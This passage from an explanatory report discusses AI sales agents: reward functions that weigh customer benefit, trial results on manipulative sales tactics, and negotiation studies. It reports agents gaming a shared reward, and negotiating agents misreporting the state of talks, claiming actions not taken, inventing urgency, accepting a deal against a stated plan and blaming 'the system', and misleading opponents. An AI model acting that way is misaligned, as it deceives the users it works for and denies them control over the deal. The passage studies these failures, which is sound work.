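### Rewards that count the customer's benefit

A more direct approach is to change what the agent learns to want. Instead of rewarding only sales, the developer could use

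reward = profit + λ × customer's benefit

where λ is the weight given to the customer. Take the anxious customers from the example above, 10% of whom buy without pressure and 15% with it. Suppose that each sale earns the shop $40. A customer who buys without pressure is better off by $20 on average, and one who buys under pressure is worse off by $10. For each anxious customer, the expected rewards are:

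- without pressure: 0.10 × 40 + λ × 0.10 × 20 = 4 + 2λ
- with pressure: 0.15 × 40 − λ × 0.15 × 10 = 6 − 1.5λ

The agent does better without pressuring the customer when 4 + 2λ > 6 − 1.5λ, or λ is above about 0.57. This means a dollar of benefit to the customer has to count for more than about 57 cents of profit.

The benefit to customers is hard to measure. A shop can see returns and complaints, but many people keep a purchase they regret. If the shop's data made the pressured sales look like a $10 gain instead of a $10 loss, λ would have to exceed 4 to have the same effect, and no company is likely to value its customers' interests at more than four times its own.

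Tannenbaum subtracted refunds and cancellations from revenue when measuring success, and found that return rates were about the same with Javo (4.0%) as without it (4.1%). This makes widespread regret less likely, but an average can't rule out regret among a few vulnerable customers.

Javo's training also included 34,000 examples of limits to respect, such as not inventing discounts. These examples lowered its score on a simulated sales test only slightly, from 7.13 to 7.01 out of 10, while its success rate on a test of following shop policy rose from 58% to 73%. In the live trial, auditors found false scarcity, false urgency or invented reviews in 0.01% of Javo's messages, compared with 0.05% for the GPT-5.2 agent. The agents also had filters and instructions against such tactics, so training alone doesn't explain the low rates. Still, if these figures are right, a sales agent can avoid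 the crudest tricks with little loss in sales performance.

Developers who build the customer's interests into an agent's training reward need a way of scoring them that the models can't easily learn to exploit. In one version of ByteDance's experiments, the sales agent and the simulated customer both learned from a single shared reward. According to Wang and colleagues, the two models developed habits that raised the reward without making the agent better at its task. The agent's success with new simulated customers fell from 89.6% to 38.0%, and the rate of unsupported claims rose from 8.5% to 23.9%.

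### An agent of one's own

People could also have their own agent deal with the seller's. Their agent doesn't get tired or embarrassed, and it could check whether an offer really ends tonight. But they would have to trust it, and Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give some reasons for caution in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*.

One study simulated 11,200 negotiations using eight language models and seven games, including the sale of a bicycle. In some, the agent received a description of what its user wanted. In others, a language model played the user. The agent could consult this user privately and needed their consent before the deal became final. The user couldn't see what the two agents said to each other.

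Agents with a user present won 13.7% more on average. They held their positions longer and made smaller concessions. The gain was 12.4% in the bicycle sale, but close to zero in two games where the players divide several kinds of goods and can both benefit from a trade. When only the price is at stake, one side's gain is the other's loss, so these benefits would shrink or vanish if everyone had such an agent.

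Most of the gain depended on the user contributing something. When the user spoke normally at first and then became passive, the gain was 7.0%. A user who only gave replies like "I'll leave it to you" gained nothing.

The agents also misled the people they were working for. In 14.3% of the negotiations with a user present, the agent misreported the state of the talks, claimed to have done something it hadn't, or invented a reason to hurry. With the passive user, the rate was still 8.6%. One agent told its user that it would make a counter-offer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system".

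An agent can't mislead a user who isn't there, so these figures don't show that a user's presence makes an agent less honest towards that user. The comparison is fairer for how agents treat their opponents. Agents misled or wrongly pressured opponents, or brought in terms that weren't up for negotiation, in 2.6% of cases without a user and 5.5% with one. Longer negotiations explained about a third of the increase. With a user present, agents also more often presented the user's flexible preference as a fixed limit, in 17.4% of negotiations compared with 2.9% without.

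None of this behaviour earned the agents more, so Pan and colleagues regard it as a failure rather than a tactic. Removing it is therefore easier to justify, but a user who judges an agent by its deals won't notice it. How often it occurs depends heavily on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 misled or wrongly hurried its user in 50.0% of negotiations, compared with 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

Some of the misreporting looks easy to prevent. The software could show the user the other side's offer, copied from the record, next to the agent's summary. A false claim that the seller won't go lower would be harder to catch this way, unless the user read the whole exchange. The experiment used simulated users, and the same model negotiated for both sides, whereas a real customer's agent might face a stronger one that the seller had trained on millions of sales.
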